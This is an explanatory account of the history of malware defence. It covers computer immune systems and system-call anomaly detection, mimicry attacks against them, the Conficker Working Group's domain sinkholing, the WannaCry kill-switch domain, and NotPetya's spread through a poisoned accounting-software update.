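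Thomas Stibor and colleagues made a more general objection in 2005. They argued that for realistic network data, no setting of the matching rule gave good coverage with a practical number of detectors. They also found that standard statistical methods for finding outliers did better than a later version of negative selection, which used numerical measurements instead of bit strings. This is a serious objection because a statistical method can describe what is normal directly, without filling the much larger space of everything else with detectors.

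### A sense of self for running programs

Forrest's group had its greatest success with a method that uses no random detectors and instead stores examples of normal behavior. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) describes the method, which records the system calls a program makes. These are requests to the core of the operating system to do things such as open a file or start another program. Malicious code that takes over a program can do little outside that program's memory without making such calls.

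The method ignores what the calls act on and records only their order. Suppose a program normally makes the calls open, read, write, close. For each call, the method notes which call comes one place later and which comes two places later:

| Call | One place later | Two places later |
|---|---|---|
| open | read | write |
| read | write | close |
| write | close | (end) |

If an attack makes the program call open, read, execute, close, the method again looks at five pairs. "Open, then read" and "read, then close two places later" are in the table. The other three pairs are mismatches because they include "execute", which the program has never called before.

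The researchers applied this mainly to sendmail, the mail program that the Morris worm had exploited. They sent 112 messages that differed in length, content and recipients, and recorded more than 1.5 million system calls. The resulting table had only about 1,500 pairs, so it was practical to store normal behavior in full. They then tried several known attacks on sendmail, including one that overflowed its memory. The attacks produced mismatches, as did some failed attacks and errors such as mail forwarded in a loop. At most around 5 percent of pairs mismatched, and well under 1 percent in one case, because the malicious part was only a short stretch of a long run. Other ordinary programs differed from normal sendmail behavior much more than the attacks did.

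The experiment showed that attacks differed from a prepared set of normal messages, but not how often real users would do something legitimate that was missing from the table. A rare message, such as a bounced message with a damaged address, may make a mail program run code it hasn't used for months. The method also monitors one program at a time, so it has to learn a separate table for each.

*Principles of a Computer Immune System* (Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 1997) proposed designing computer defenses to allow for imperfect detection. Its other principles included responding automatically and having no component that the rest of the system had to trust. Anil Somayaji applied this approach in pH, an addition to the Linux operating system. The name is short for "process homeostasis", after the body's ability to keep its internal conditions stable. pH compared every program's system calls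 with a learned table and slowed down programs that behaved unusually.

The delay doubled with each mismatch among the program's last 128 calls. With a starting delay of 0.01 seconds, three mismatches made the program wait 0.08 seconds before each call, which a user would probably not notice. Ten mismatches made it wait about 10 seconds, and twenty made it wait nearly three hours. Somayaji and Forrest reported in 2000 that such delays stopped attacks on a remote-login service and on sendmail. In many cases the attacker's connection would time out.

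Slowing a program is a milder response than deleting it, which matters when a detector often makes mistakes. An isolated false alarm delays a program by only a fraction of a second, and an administrator can lift a longer delay with nothing lost. A slowed worm also infects fewer machines before somebody notices it. Williamson's limit on new contacts had a similar effect, but it relied on the malicious program trying to contact many machines, and pH did not.

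### Attacks that imitate normal behavior

An attacker could fake a normal order of system calls. David Wagner and Paolo Soto explained how in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002), using pH as their main example. If an attacker wants to call open, write and close, but the program never makes those calls in that order, the attacker can insert other calls until the whole sequence looks normal. The extra calls can be useless, such as trying to open a file that doesn't exist and ignoring the error, or reading zero bytes. pH recorded the name of each call but not its arguments or result, so it couldn't distinguish useless calls from real ones.

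Wagner and Soto used a computer to search for a sequence of system calls that contained the ones the attack needed, in the right order, and that pH would accept throughout. They started with a known attack on a file-transfer server that opened a command shell. They could not fit this into the server's normal behavior, so they changed the goal and found an acceptable sequence that added an account with full privileges to the computer's password file. The attacker could log in with that account later.

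The attacker had to know how pH worked and have a good idea of what the server normally did. They could learn the server's normal behavior by running the same server at home. All the planning took place before the attack, so a worm with fixed code could have carried the finished sequence. But it would have used the same sequence on every machine, and machines where people used the server differently might have had different tables. On those machines, the sequence might have caused enough mismatches for pH to slow the worm, which could not have searched for a better sequence by itself.

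Defenders can make imitation harder by recording more about each call, such as which file it opens and which part of the program made it. But the more detail they record, the more legitimate behavior will be missing from the table, which increases false alarms.

Normal behavior also keeps changing. An update can alter a program's sequence of calls, and an administrator may run a backup in a new way. A system that stops learning after its training period will raise more and more false alarms, but if it keeps learning, an attacker can introduce unusual behavior gradually until the system accepts it as normal. pH kept learning and adopted a new table once a program had been stable for long enough, so it was open to this kind of gradual attack. Any malicious activity already present when training starts also becomes part of "self".

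### Danger in place of foreignness

Immunologists had meanwhile begun to question whether the body reacts to everything foreign. It tolerates food and useful gut bacteria, for example. In 1994 Polly Matzinger proposed the danger theory, which holds that the immune system responds mainly to signs of damage, such as substances that leak from cells when they die violently. In the revised view, as *Immuno Inspired Autonomic System for Cyber Defense* describes it, the immune system tells "some self from some non-self".

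From about 2002, computer scientists used this theory to answer the objection about changing behavior. Under it, a harmless new program would no longer raise an alarm just because it was new. Kephart had made much the same point earlier. He said the real task was to separate harmful software from harmless, and that foreignness was only a convenient substitute for harmfulness in animals.

The best-known result is the dendritic cell algorithm, named after the immune cells that collect samples from tissue and carry them to T cells. In the algorithm, many simulated cells each collect signals about the state of the computer for a while, along with the names of the programs active at the time. Some signals suggest danger, such as a burst of failed connections, while others suggest that all is well. When a cell has collected enough signals, it labels everything in its sample as dangerous or safe,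 depending on which kind of signal was stronger. Each program's score is the share of its appearances that cells labeled dangerous. If a program appears in 200 samples and cells labeled 180 of them dangerous, its score is 0.9.

In experiments the algorithm detected botnet software and port scans, in which an attacker tests one machine after another for open services, with relatively few false alarms. An innocent program can still get a high score if it is active whenever a malicious one is. Somebody also has to decide in advance which signals indicate danger, so the algorithm can't detect every unfamiliar attack. For example, a program that quietly steals one password file may never cause a burst of failed connections. In 2009 Stibor and others showed that the step in which the simulated cells weigh their signals is equivalent to a set of linear classifiers, a much older and simpler technique.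 The theory had given researchers a good reason to combine evidence of harm with information about programs, but they could have done so without simulating cells.

### What endpoint security kept

Antivirus programs and other software that protects individual computers and phones, now called endpoint security, owe more to IBM's work than to Forrest's. Products routinely send unknown files to the vendor's servers, where automated systems run the files in isolation, record what they do and distribute the verdict to other customers. This is essentially the 1999 design with more computing power. Decoys also remain in use, as files that no legitimate program has a reason to touch. If a program starts encrypting them, the security software can stop it.

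The idea of watching what programs do has survived as well. Hofmeyr founded Sana Security to sell protection based on program behavior, and the antivirus company AVG bought it in 2009. Modern products monitor events such as one program starting another or changing a system setting, and many compare them with what is usual for that computer or user. Because so many unusual events are harmless, these products generally treat each one as one piece of evidence among several. Linux can also restrict which system calls a program may make, and web browsers use this to limit the damage from an exploit. But developers normally write the list of permitted calls in advance, so the computer does not have to learn which calls are normal, and an attacker cannot gradually retrain it.

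Negative selection has mostly remained in research. In *Computer Immunology*, Forrest and Beauchemin (2006) say that artificial immune systems have solved practical engineering problems "in some cases", and that they also help immunologists test hypotheses. Stratosphere's *Architecture Design of Slips Immune* still draws on the older ideas. It describes a design for an open-source network defense that combines partly random detectors, negative selection, danger signals and a memory of successful detectors. Computers warn each other directly, much as they would have with Kephart's kill signal, and cut off an attacker by blocking its traffic or diverting it within the local network.

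Commercial products did not adopt Forrest's idea of giving every computer different detectors. Identical rules are much easier to test, and support staff can explain the same alarm to every customer. But an attacker who gets past the rules on one computer can expect to get past them on the others, and a faulty rule can fail everywhere at once, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024.

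## How did defenders cut Conficker off from its operators?

Antivirus programs and artificial immune systems look for malicious code on the infected machine. Defenders can also leave the code in place and block its communication with its operator. Their biggest attempt to do this was against Conficker, a worm that began spreading through Windows computers in November 2008. Within months they had cut millions of machines off from the worm's operators, though many of those machines stayed infected for years.

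### How an infected machine finds its operator

The worm on the dentist's computer reported to an internet address written into its code. If the address is a number, such as 192.0.2.7, anyone who analyzes the code can find it and ask the network provider to disconnect the server there. A domain name, such as example.com, is more useful to the operator, who can move to a new server and point the name to that server's number.

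The domain name system translates names into the numeric addresses computers use to reach each other. Every name ends in a top-level domain, such as .com or .cn, and an organization called a registry keeps the list of names under each one. When a computer looks up example.com, the .com registry directs the request to the server responsible for that name, and that server supplies the address. Whoever registers a name, usually for a few dollars a year, chooses that server and so controls which address computers get when they look up the name.

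If defenders register the domain name first, or persuade the registry to hand it over, they can point it to a sinkhole, a server they run themselves. The infected machine then connects to the sinkhole for instructions on its usual schedule. A registry can also block the name so that nobody can use it. This keeps the operator out just as well, but the defenders learn nothing about the machines that look it up.

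Conficker made this harder with a domain generation algorithm, a rule that computed a list of meaningless domain names from the date. Every infected machine computed the same list on a given day, so the operators could work it out in advance, register one of the names and wait for the machines to connect. The first version, Conficker A, generated 250 names a day and tried them every three hours. The defenders had to control all 250 names every day for as long as infected machines remained, because the operators needed only one.

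### What a sinkhole shows and what it misses

A sinkhole records the time of each connection and the address of the machine that made it. Nearly every connection comes from an infected machine, because hardly anyone else has a reason to look up such names. Defenders can use the records to estimate a botnet's size, warn the owners of infected machines, and spot a new version of the malware when the machines start to behave differently. The method is still in use. According to NCSC Ireland, the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit security group, has sinkholed nearly 3 million devices infected with malware called BADBOX 2.0.

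The number of IP addresses can differ from the number of infected machines, however. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) points out that a Dutch internet subscriber may keep the same address for months, while a German one typically gets a new address every 24 hours. One infected computer in Germany can therefore be counted as seven over a week. Counts can also be too low, because fifty infected computers in an office may share one public address.

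Some infected machines never reach a sinkhole, for example because a firewall stops them. *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope* (Aben, 2009) compares sinkhole records with those of a network telescope, a large block of mostly unused addresses that receives worms' random probes. On January 25, 2009, the sinkhole data contained 1.51 million addresses and the telescope data contained 1.27 million, with 580,722 in both. If the two methods detected infected machines independently, the total would be 1.51 million × 1.27 million / 580,722, or about 3.3 million addresses. This estimate is rough because other programs caused some of the scanning, but it suggests that the sinkholes missed more than half of the infected addresses.

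A sinkhole also doesn't remove the worm, and a machine that has lost its operator goes on infecting others. Owning the domain names let the defenders keep Conficker's operators out, but they couldn't use the names to tell the worm to delete itself. From its first version, the worm rejected any file not signed with the operators' private key.

### From the patch to the second version

Microsoft released a patch for the flaw on October 23, 2008, ahead of its usual monthly schedule, because attackers already had working exploits. Conficker A appeared 29 days later, on November 21. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that the research institute SRI International normally saw about 3,000 infected computers an hour probing its network telescope. Within 15 hours the number rose to 115,000. The security company Qualys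 estimated in January 2009 that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch.

Phillip Porras and his team at SRI infected test machines and changed their clocks. The worm then generated the list of domain names for whatever date the clock showed, as Krebs reported in *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm* (2009). Other researchers reverse-engineered the code and reproduced the rule for generating the names. With either method, defenders could learn every name the worm would try on any future day.

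When Porras's group looked up the domain names, it found that other researchers and antivirus companies had already registered hundreds of them, mostly to count infections. Nobody was coordinating the registrations. The FBI was investigating people who had registered such domains, and at least one researcher had registered some under the names of the FBI and Microsoft.

Another botnet, Srizbi, had just recovered after defenders stopped registering its domain names. It sent billions of spam emails a day until November 2008, when internet providers shut down its control servers. As a fallback, its machines looked for four new domain names every 72 hours. The security company FireEye registered these names for a few weeks but gave up as the costs mounted. A day later somebody else registered the next ones, and Srizbi started sending spam again.

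Conficker B followed on December 29, 38 days after version A. It could also spread through USB drives and by guessing weak passwords, so it got into networks that version A could not reach. It tried 250 domain names a day under eight top-level domains instead of five. Some of the changes were clearly responses to the defenders. Version A fetched a file from a public website to find out which country a computer was in, but somebody had cut off access to that file, so version B carried its own copy. Version B also avoided addresses known to belong to security researchers and disabled many antivirus products.

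By late January a small company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 domain names a day at its own expense. At ten dollars a name, that would cost $5,000 a day indefinitely. On January 28 the company asked for help from the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system.

### Getting the registries to cooperate

Registries could block the names much more cheaply than outsiders could buy them. But ICANN's contracts with the .com, .net and .org registries barred them from reserving names on their own initiative, and ICANN charged a fee for each registration.

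On February 3, 2009, ICANN's managers and lawyers met in Atlanta with security researchers, the FBI and three companies, VeriSign, Afilias and Neustar, which together ran all five top-level domains that version A used. The registries volunteered to block the names, and ICANN waived its fees and the contract terms that would have prevented this. ICANN had no such authority over version B's three additional top-level domains, which belonged to countries and territories, including China. Members of the group had worried about China, but its registry agreed soon after a public holiday. According to some analysts, the Chinese registry even took over names that other people had already registered, without checking who those people were.

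The group called itself the Conficker Working Group and went public on February 12, when Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of those responsible for the worm. By then the group had secured every domain name that versions A and B would try over the next ten days.

Some names on the lists already had legitimate owners. In early March, security researchers noticed that on March 13 infected machines would try to contact a name owned by Southwest Airlines. Millions of machines connecting at once could have slowed or stopped the airline's website, so Southwest redirected the name to one of the group's sinkholes. If an existing site looked suspicious, the registrar or registry usually shut it down, and a surprising number were spreading other malware. The group also shut down a few innocent sites by mistake and restored them when the owners complained.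 No law or regulator had given the group the power to shut down sites. The Rendon Group acknowledges this problem but considers the shutdowns essential.

The next version of Conficker used more than a hundred top-level domains, most of them belonging to countries, and the group had less than a month to contact their registries. ICANN had never had to reach all of them in an emergency, and some of its contact details were wrong. It sent each registry a list of the names to block and an explanation of why this was urgent. Some registries replied that they needed a court order, and one thought ICANN was threatening it. Most eventually cooperated without payment. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) observes that waiting even one day for a court order can be too long when the list changes daily. But the lists were predictable, so a registry could get an order in advance once somebody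 had analyzed the new version.

### Fifty thousand names a day

On February 16, four days after the group's announcement, researchers found a variant that could receive updates without contacting any name on the list. SRI called it B++. Version C, a major rewrite, followed at the beginning of March. (Microsoft calls these two variants C and D. The letters here are SRI's.)

From April 1, version C would compute 50,000 names a day under about 110 top-level domains. Each machine would try only 500 of them, so it had a 1 percent chance of trying any particular name. If the operators controlled m names, a machine would try at least one of them with a probability of about

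1 − 0.99^m

The operators would reach 1 percent of the infected machines that day if they registered one name. If the list was spread evenly across registries and a single registry refused to block its names, the operators could register all of that registry's names for one day, about 455, and reach 99 percent of the machines. The defenders therefore needed almost every registry in the world to take part.

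Version C also had a peer-to-peer channel through which infected machines could pass new code directly to one another. The machines found their peers by scanning, as Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran describe in *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (2009), so the channel did not need the domain name system. An update that reached 1 percent of the machines through a domain name could then spread to the rest over this channel. Some members of the working group suspected that the 50,000 domain names were mainly meant to waste the group's time.

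The defenders also made mistakes. Some machines received version C on March 5, and on March 10 and 17 errors in the lists left two of the older versions' domain names unregistered (the Rendon Group gives the number as three elsewhere in its study). Nearly a million machines moved from the older versions to version C, and on March 19 one member wrote to the others, "We've lost the battle from a/b to c."

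Nothing happened on April 1, though the news media had expected a disaster. The Rendon Group says the defenders had blocked all the domain names, which is hard to reconcile with its remark that a few registries refused. The operators may not have tried to use them. On April 7 they instead used the peer-to-peer channel to send version E, which installed a spam program and a fake antivirus product that demanded payment. Version E was set to delete itself on May 3 and leave version C behind.

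Defenders can sinkhole some peer-to-peer botnets too, typically by getting infected machines to accept the defenders' computers as peers and drop the real ones. A US Justice Department announcement of September 1, 2026, listed in Shadowserver's *Media Coverage*, describes such an operation against the Sality botnet. Against Conficker C, the working group had only the domain names to work with.

### How long did each move take?

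| Date | Side | Move | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 23, 2008 | Defenders | Microsoft releases the patch | |
| November 21 | Operators | Version A | 29 days after the patch |
| Late November | Defenders | Predict the lists and register some names | Days after version A |
| December 29 | Operators | Version B | 38 days after version A |
| February 3–12, 2009 | Defenders | Registries agree to block all names | 5 to 6 weeks after version B |
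| February 16 | Operators | Version B++ | 4 days after the public announcement |
| March 4–5 | Operators | Version C | 3 weeks after the announcement |
| March 8 | Defenders | SRI publishes an analysis of version C | 3 days after capturing a sample |
| April 1 | Defenders | Registries worldwide block version C's names | 24 days after the analysis |
| April 7 | Operators | Version E | 6 days after the new lists began |

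The shortest intervals probably overstate the operators' speed. The operators may have started on version B++ well before the group's announcement, because researchers had been registering domain names since November and a February 6 article had revealed that two companies planned to do so systematically. Judging by the longer intervals, the operators needed three to six weeks to produce a substantial new version.

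The defenders kept up, though with difficulty. Kandek of Qualys complained in InternetNews.com's *Conficker* that each new version "need[s] to be analyzed each time from scratch". SRI International's *Conficker Diary* (2009) shows that SRI described B++ within two days of its discovery. The operators wrote the date of April 1 into version C, so the defenders knew how long they had.

The operators' greatest difficulty, however, was delivering updates. They could write a better version in a few weeks, but the defenders held the domain names that machines with version A or B checked for updates. Those machines could not detect the problem and switch to another channel. They kept trying the day's list of names every three hours, as programmed, and most never received version C.

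### Control denied, machines not cleaned

The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the working group, and members also reviewed the draft report, so the report's verdict is largely the defenders' own. All but one of the 15 considered the group at least a qualified success at preventing a major attack. They gave much of the credit to ICANN and the registries, and ICANN later created a formal procedure for registries to request waivers in an emergency.

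Members described the effort to clean infected machines with words like "absolute failure". One year after the outbreak, about 6 million IP addresses still showed infections with version A or B, which the study estimates represented 5 to 13 million computers. Version C infections had fallen from over a million addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December.

Version B and its successors were built to resist cleaning. They blocked access to the websites of Microsoft and antivirus companies, and version C stopped Windows from starting in safe mode, which people use for repairs. Organizations told The Honeynet Project, a group of volunteer researchers, that machines they had cleaned were reinfected after a restart. People also saved their files on a USB drive before cleaning a computer and then reinfected it from the drive.

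The blocking gave defenders a simple test. One member of the group made an "eye chart", a web page with pictures from security companies' sites next to pictures from other sites. If only the pictures from the other sites loaded, the computer probably had Conficker. The test could detect version B and its successors because all copies of a version blocked the same sites. It could not detect version A, which didn't block security sites.

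The group had not identified the worm's author. Members regarded that as a job for the police, and several thought an arrest might be the only way to end the threat for good. The group got little help from the US government. One member described the government's contribution as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", although government money did pay for SRI's research.

The group also depended on unpaid work. Many members had other jobs and checked lists at night and on weekends, which is partly why they missed some names. By late March more than 300 people were on the group's mailing list, and some worried that the worm's author was among them. When the Rendon Group asked whether the security community could have handled two such worms at once, one member said they would have found a way, and another said there was "no chance".

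### Did the operators ever mean to use it?

Conficker was never used in the large attack that many people feared, and some researchers came to suspect that its operators had never planned one. They thought the worm might have been a feint, meant to test the defenders or keep them busy while criminals made money with other malware. One member believed that Zeus, a program that steals banking passwords, had grown so large because everybody was working on Conficker. The operators also don't seem to have tried very hard to reach the infected machines. Members thought a determined operator would eventually have found an unregistered domain name, but the Rendon Group knew of no attempt to update any machine after April 2009.

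An ordinary criminal business explains more of Conficker's history than a distraction does. Version A contained code to download a file from trafficconverter.biz, a site that paid people to install fake antivirus software, and less than five months later version E installed software of that kind. An operator who wanted only a distraction would have had little reason to sign the updates or to write four new versions in that time.

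Asghari and colleagues report that the fake product cost $50 to $100, that close to a million people bought it, and that in 2011 police in several countries arrested people connected with the $72 million business. Conficker can't account for most of those sales. Only about a million addresses had version C in April 2009, so for Conficker to account for all of them, nearly every address would have had to belong to a buyer. The operators were probably renting out the botnet to a larger business.

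It is harder to know whether the working group prevented something worse. After April 1 the operators could still reach machines with version C through the peer-to-peer channel, but they used them only to spread spam and fake antivirus software, for less than a month. Losing the domain names does not explain why they did so little with machines they still controlled. The publicity may have frightened them off, as some members of the group believed. The evidence that the group prevented harm is better for versions A and B, where several million machines kept checking for instructions and, apart from the errors in March, apparently received none.

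### Six years later

The operators abandoned Conficker, but the worm kept spreading. Asghari and colleagues used sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014 to measure how quickly people in 62 countries removed it. They limited the error from changing IP addresses by counting the different addresses that connected within each hour and averaging these counts. They then divided each country's average by its number of broadband subscribers. An hourly count misses machines that are switched off or silent, but this matters little for measuring how fast infections decline. They left out India because so many customers there share addresses that the counts would have meant little.

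They then fitted a curve in two parts to each country's data. The first part is the growth equation that Staniford and colleagues had used for Code Red. The second part begins at the peak, when there are H infections at time t_P, and describes a steady decline:

infections = H e^(−γ(t − t_P))

In the typical country, infections peaked around the end of 2010, more than a year and a half after the operators sent their last update. After that, the median decay rate γ was 0.009 per week, so infections fell by 37 percent a year (1 − e^(−0.009 × 52)) and halved every 77 weeks. The decline ranged from about 23 percent a year in the slowest countries to over 50 percent in the fastest.

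Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centers that helped internet providers notify customers and clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these centers sped up Conficker's removal. The difference in rates of decline between countries with and without a center was so small that chance alone would produce one at least as large about half the time (p = 0.54). With so few centers, the test could have missed a modest effect. Some providers may also have ignored Conficker because it no longer had an operator. In Germany, much of the work against it came before the center opened in 2010.

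Other differences between countries mattered far more for the height of the peak. Other things being equal, countries with a lot of unlicensed software had 5.5 times as many infections per user of a vulnerable Windows version as countries with little. Countries with less developed information technology had 2.2 times as many as countries where it was more developed. Together these two factors explained 78 percent of the variation. Many users of unlicensed Windows turned updates off because they feared losing the software, even though Microsoft offered security updates for unlicensed copies.

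In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than Windows XP and Vista, the versions it mainly infected. People whose computers stayed infected were apparently less likely than others to replace an old computer, and whatever automatic cleanup existed was not reaching their machines.

Other operators can also take over a machine that nobody looks after. Asghari and colleagues compared their Conficker records with those from a sinkhole for GameOver Zeus, a later and more dangerous botnet. Over six weeks in late 2014, 15 percent of the addresses with GameOver Zeus also appeared in the Conficker records. Changing and shared addresses may inflate this figure, but a day-by-day comparison still gave 6 percent, a large overlap given that each botnet had infected only a small share of all subscribers.

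Asghari and colleagues estimated that nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. About a year later, the security company DomainTools reported that sinkholes routinely recorded more than 700,000 infected IP addresses still checking for commands from operators who had sent none since 2009.

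## What stopped WannaCry, and why did NotPetya do more damage?

Defenders had to control hundreds of domain names a day, and later tens of thousands, to keep Conficker's operators from commanding infected computers. In May 2017, registering a single domain name halted most copies of WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom. NotPetya, which used the same exploit less than seven weeks later, could not be stopped this way and may have done ten times as much damage.

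### From the patch to the two attacks

On March 14, 2017, Microsoft released a patch for flaws in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. Quartz's *Inside the digital heist that terrorized the world* points out that Microsoft did not credit anyone with finding the flaws, although it does so in nearly all its security updates. On April 14, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a collection of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One of them was EternalBlue, an exploit for these flaws that needed no action by the user.

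Very few organizations could have written such an exploit, but now anyone could download it. According to Security Affairs' *Some machines can't be infected by WannaCry*, the first malware to use it was Adylkuzz, which mined cryptocurrency for its operator on infected machines. WannaCry followed on May 12, 59 days after the patch, and NotPetya on June 27, 105 days after the patch.

WannaCry had existed as ordinary ransomware since at least February. SecureWorks' *WCry Ransomware Analysis* attributes its rapid spread in May to a separate worm component. An infection took four steps:

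1. An infected machine looks for others on its own network and at random internet addresses.
2. If it finds one with the flaw, the exploit installs a back door, through which the worm sends a copy of itself and starts it.
3. The new copy tries to connect to a web address with a long, meaningless name. If the connection succeeds, the copy quits.
4. If the connection fails, the copy starts looking for more machines. It also unpacks a second program, which encrypts the user's files and demands $300 in bitcoin.

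### The unregistered domain name

Nobody owned the domain name in the third step, so at first the connection always failed. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher who tracked botnets for the security company Kryptos Logic, described what happened next in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), a post he wrote under the pseudonym MalwareTech. At about 2:30 p.m. he saw reports of attacks on hospitals across Britain. He got a sample of the worm, ran it on an isolated machine and saw it look up an unregistered name. He immediately registered the name and pointed it to a sinkhole, as he had done with several thousand others in the past year. He wanted to count infections and did not know what the name was for.

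The effect of registering the name became clear only that evening. Hutchins had sent the sample to an analyst, who could not get it to do anything. At about 6:30 p.m. an employee read the code and concluded that registering the name had set off the encryption, while Darien Huss of the security company Proofpoint had concluded that it had stopped the worm. Hutchins ran the sample again and nothing happened. He then changed a setting on his test machine so that the connection would fail, and this time the worm encrypted the files, which confirmed that Huss was right.

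Halstead and Righetti put the registration about seven hours into the attack, by which time WannaCry had infected some 230,000 machines.

WannaCry's creators have never explained the check. Hutchins thought it was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers often run malware in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and some sandboxes answer every lookup, even for names that don't exist. Malware can therefore look up a nonexistent name and quit if it gets an answer. Another program, Necurs, does this with five random names and quits only if all five lead to the same address. WannaCry used one fixed name, so once somebody registered it, the check would have mistaken every computer that could reach it for a sandbox. The creators may instead have wanted an emergency stop, like the one Shoch and Hupp built into their worm, but leaving the name for anyone to buy would then be odd.

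The worm applied the same rule on each new machine and quit, whereas a person carrying out the attack by hand would soon have wondered why every computer seemed to be a sandbox.

### What happened in English hospitals

According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), WannaCry locked staff out of computers at 34 of England's 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run hospitals and some other services, and at 595 family doctors' practices. Another 46 trusts were not infected but reported disruption, often because they had shut down systems as a precaution or shared systems with an infected trust.

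The NHS counted 6,912 canceled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,500, based on the usual ratio of follow-up appointments to first ones. At least 139 patients had an urgent referral for possible cancer canceled, and five hospitals sent some emergency patients elsewhere. Trusts reported no harm to patients. The health department said no trust paid the ransom.

Every infected organization had Windows machines that were unpatched or no longer supported by Microsoft. The NHS's technology body had told trusts to install the patch on March 17 and again on April 28, but nobody checked whether they had. Before the attack, the same body had inspected security at 88 trusts, and none had passed. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7 and could have been patched, though much of the blame went to the unsupported Windows XP. When Kryptos Logic tested the worm on Windows XP, the machines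 crashed or did not get infected.

Some trusts turned off their email to protect themselves and then could not receive instructions, as had happened at several sites during the Morris worm. Staff used WhatsApp on their own phones instead.

Some evidence suggests that registering the domain spared other trusts. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in two regions that NHS England believes the worm reached early in the day, before the registration. The NHS later found 21 more trusts where systems had contacted the domain but no one was locked out, though some of that traffic may have come from the trusts' own security checks.

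### Infected but not encrypted

Registering the domain didn't decrypt files, patch machines, or remove the worm from machines that already had it. The worm kept using EternalBlue to get into unpatched machines and start there, but it quit when it reached the domain.

Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), posted two weeks after the outbreak, reports connections from about 727,000 internet addresses that probably had infected machines behind them. The company estimated that the worm had encrypted files on a few hundred thousand machines and had got into another two to three million without encrypting any. It also claimed that the sinkhole had averted 14 to 16 million "infections and reinfections", but that figure counts some machines repeatedly, and the company had an interest in reporting a large number. At one organization, a single infection on May 18 grew into nearly 150,000 connections within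 a week, which staff may not have noticed because they lost no files.

The protection worked only if the machine could reach the domain. Many companies route web traffic through an intermediate server called a proxy. BlackBerry (2017) found that WannaCry ignored proxy settings and tried to connect directly, so on some company networks the connection failed and the attack went ahead. Some network operators may also have blocked the domain. That is a sensible response to most malware, but here it would have removed the protection. Kryptos Logic also had to keep the sinkhole running while other attackers tried to overload it, some with the Mirai botnet.

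### Variants with a broken payload

Hutchins warned in his post that somebody could remove the check. Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock*, a 2019 study for the security company Sophos, describes later versions that bypassed it. In the last three months of 2018, Sophos's software blocked 5.1 million attempts to infect its customers' machines with WannaCry, and only 40 of them involved the original file. Mackenzie identified 12,481 different files and obtained 2,725 of them. Those 2,725 accounted for nearly 98 percent of the attempts, and all of them bypassed the check. Somebody had apparently edited the finished program directly, which suggests that the original programmers did not make the changes.

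None of these versions could encrypt anything, because the archive that held the encryption program was damaged in every one. The most common version appeared on May 14, 2017, two days after the outbreak, with the check disabled and the archive already damaged. That combination probably helped it survive, because the check could no longer stop it and, without a ransom note, people had little reason to look for it. Mild strains of a disease can outlast severe ones in a similar way, but people made the changes to this worm.

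These variants also make the later sinkhole figures harder to interpret. Jamie Hankins, who had worked with Hutchins, said the domain prevented about 60 million attacks in June 2019 alone. But in about half of the files Mackenzie examined, the domain name was intact and the edit only made the worm ignore the result. Those copies would still contact the sinkhole, so some of the 60 million connections may have come from copies it did not stop.

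### Did the broken versions work like a vaccine?

Mackenzie compares the broken versions of WannaCry to a vaccine. He writes that the worm skips a machine that already has any version of it, so a harmless copy would keep a harmful one out. He stresses, however, that nobody should want this kind of protection.

It is doubtful that one WannaCry infection prevents another. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), a follow-up post from December, includes part of the code and concludes that the worm attacks vulnerable machines "regardless of preexisting infection". The SecureWorks analysis, reprinted as Asia Pacific Security Magazine's *WCry Ransomware Analysis*, did find a check for an earlier copy, but that check is in the encryption program, which quits if it finds a certain marker. A version that can't unpack the encryption program would presumably never set the marker. Adylkuzz is a clearer case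 of one infection preventing another, because it blocked the file-sharing service on machines it infected and so shut out WannaCry.

Even if Mackenzie is right, a broken copy of WannaCry lacks a vaccine's main benefit. A weakened strain of a virus trains the immune system, which can go on protecting the body long after the strain is gone. Removing the broken worm leaves a computer as vulnerable as before, and even while the worm is there, other malware can use the same flaw. A closer biological parallel is *superinfection exclusion*, in which a cell infected with one virus resists a second infection by the same or a closely related virus. The patch did what a vaccine does without leaving malicious code on the machine.

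### NotPetya enters through an update

NotPetya's attackers broke into the company that made M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many businesses in Ukraine used for their taxes, and sent out the worm as a software update. Customers' computers accepted it because it came from the company's own server, so the attackers did not need to find vulnerable machines on the internet. Installing updates promptly was the best protection against WannaCry, but it exposed these customers to NotPetya.

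Inside a network, NotPetya used EternalBlue and another leaked NSA exploit against unpatched machines. It also searched each infected machine's memory for its users' login details, then used them to log in to other machines and run itself there with Windows' own administration tools. This looked like an administrator's routine work, and the patch didn't prevent it. If an administrator of a thousand patched computers had recently logged in to the one with M.E.Doc, NotPetya could take over all the others.

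The Morris worm had also exploited passwords and trust between machines, and human intruders routinely do the same. NotPetya did it with fixed code, which worked because many companies ran their Windows networks in much the same way.

NotPetya displayed a ransom note, but victims could not recover their files even by paying. It had no domain name that someone could register to stop it. Researchers soon found that it would quit if a file with a certain name already existed on the machine, much as an empty folder had stopped the Morris worm at Purdue. But administrators had to create this file on each computer before NotPetya arrived, and many had already lost their networks by the time researchers discovered this.

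The shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in its Ukrainian operation, according to Halstead and Righetti, who draw on the journalist Andy Greenberg's reporting. From there NotPetya spread through the company's network and nearly wiped all its data. One backup of a domain controller, a server that stores a network's accounts and permissions, survived in Ghana because a power outage had hit the site shortly before the attack. Maersk put its losses at $200 million to $300 million.

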